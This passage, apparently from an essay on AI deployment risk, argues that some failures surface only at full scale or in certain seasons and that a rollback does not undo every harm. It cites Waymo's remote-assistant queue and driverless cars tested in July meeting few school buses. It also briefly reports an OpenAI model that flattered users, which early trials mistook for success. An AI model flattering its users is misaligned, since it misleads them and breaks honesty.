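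Someone also has to recognise the failure. Early users of OpenAI's flattering model seemed to like it, so the mistake looked like a success in the trial. Some failures appear only when the whole fleet is running, like the queue for Waymo's remote assistants, which would never have formed with a hundredth as many cars. Others appear only at certain times of year. For example, driverless cars tested in July would meet hardly any school buses.

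The last assumption is that the developer can undo the harm after noticing it. OpenAI could restore an earlier model within days, and most users lost little. A car company can recall its software just as quickly after a car hits someone, but the recall doesn't undo the injury.
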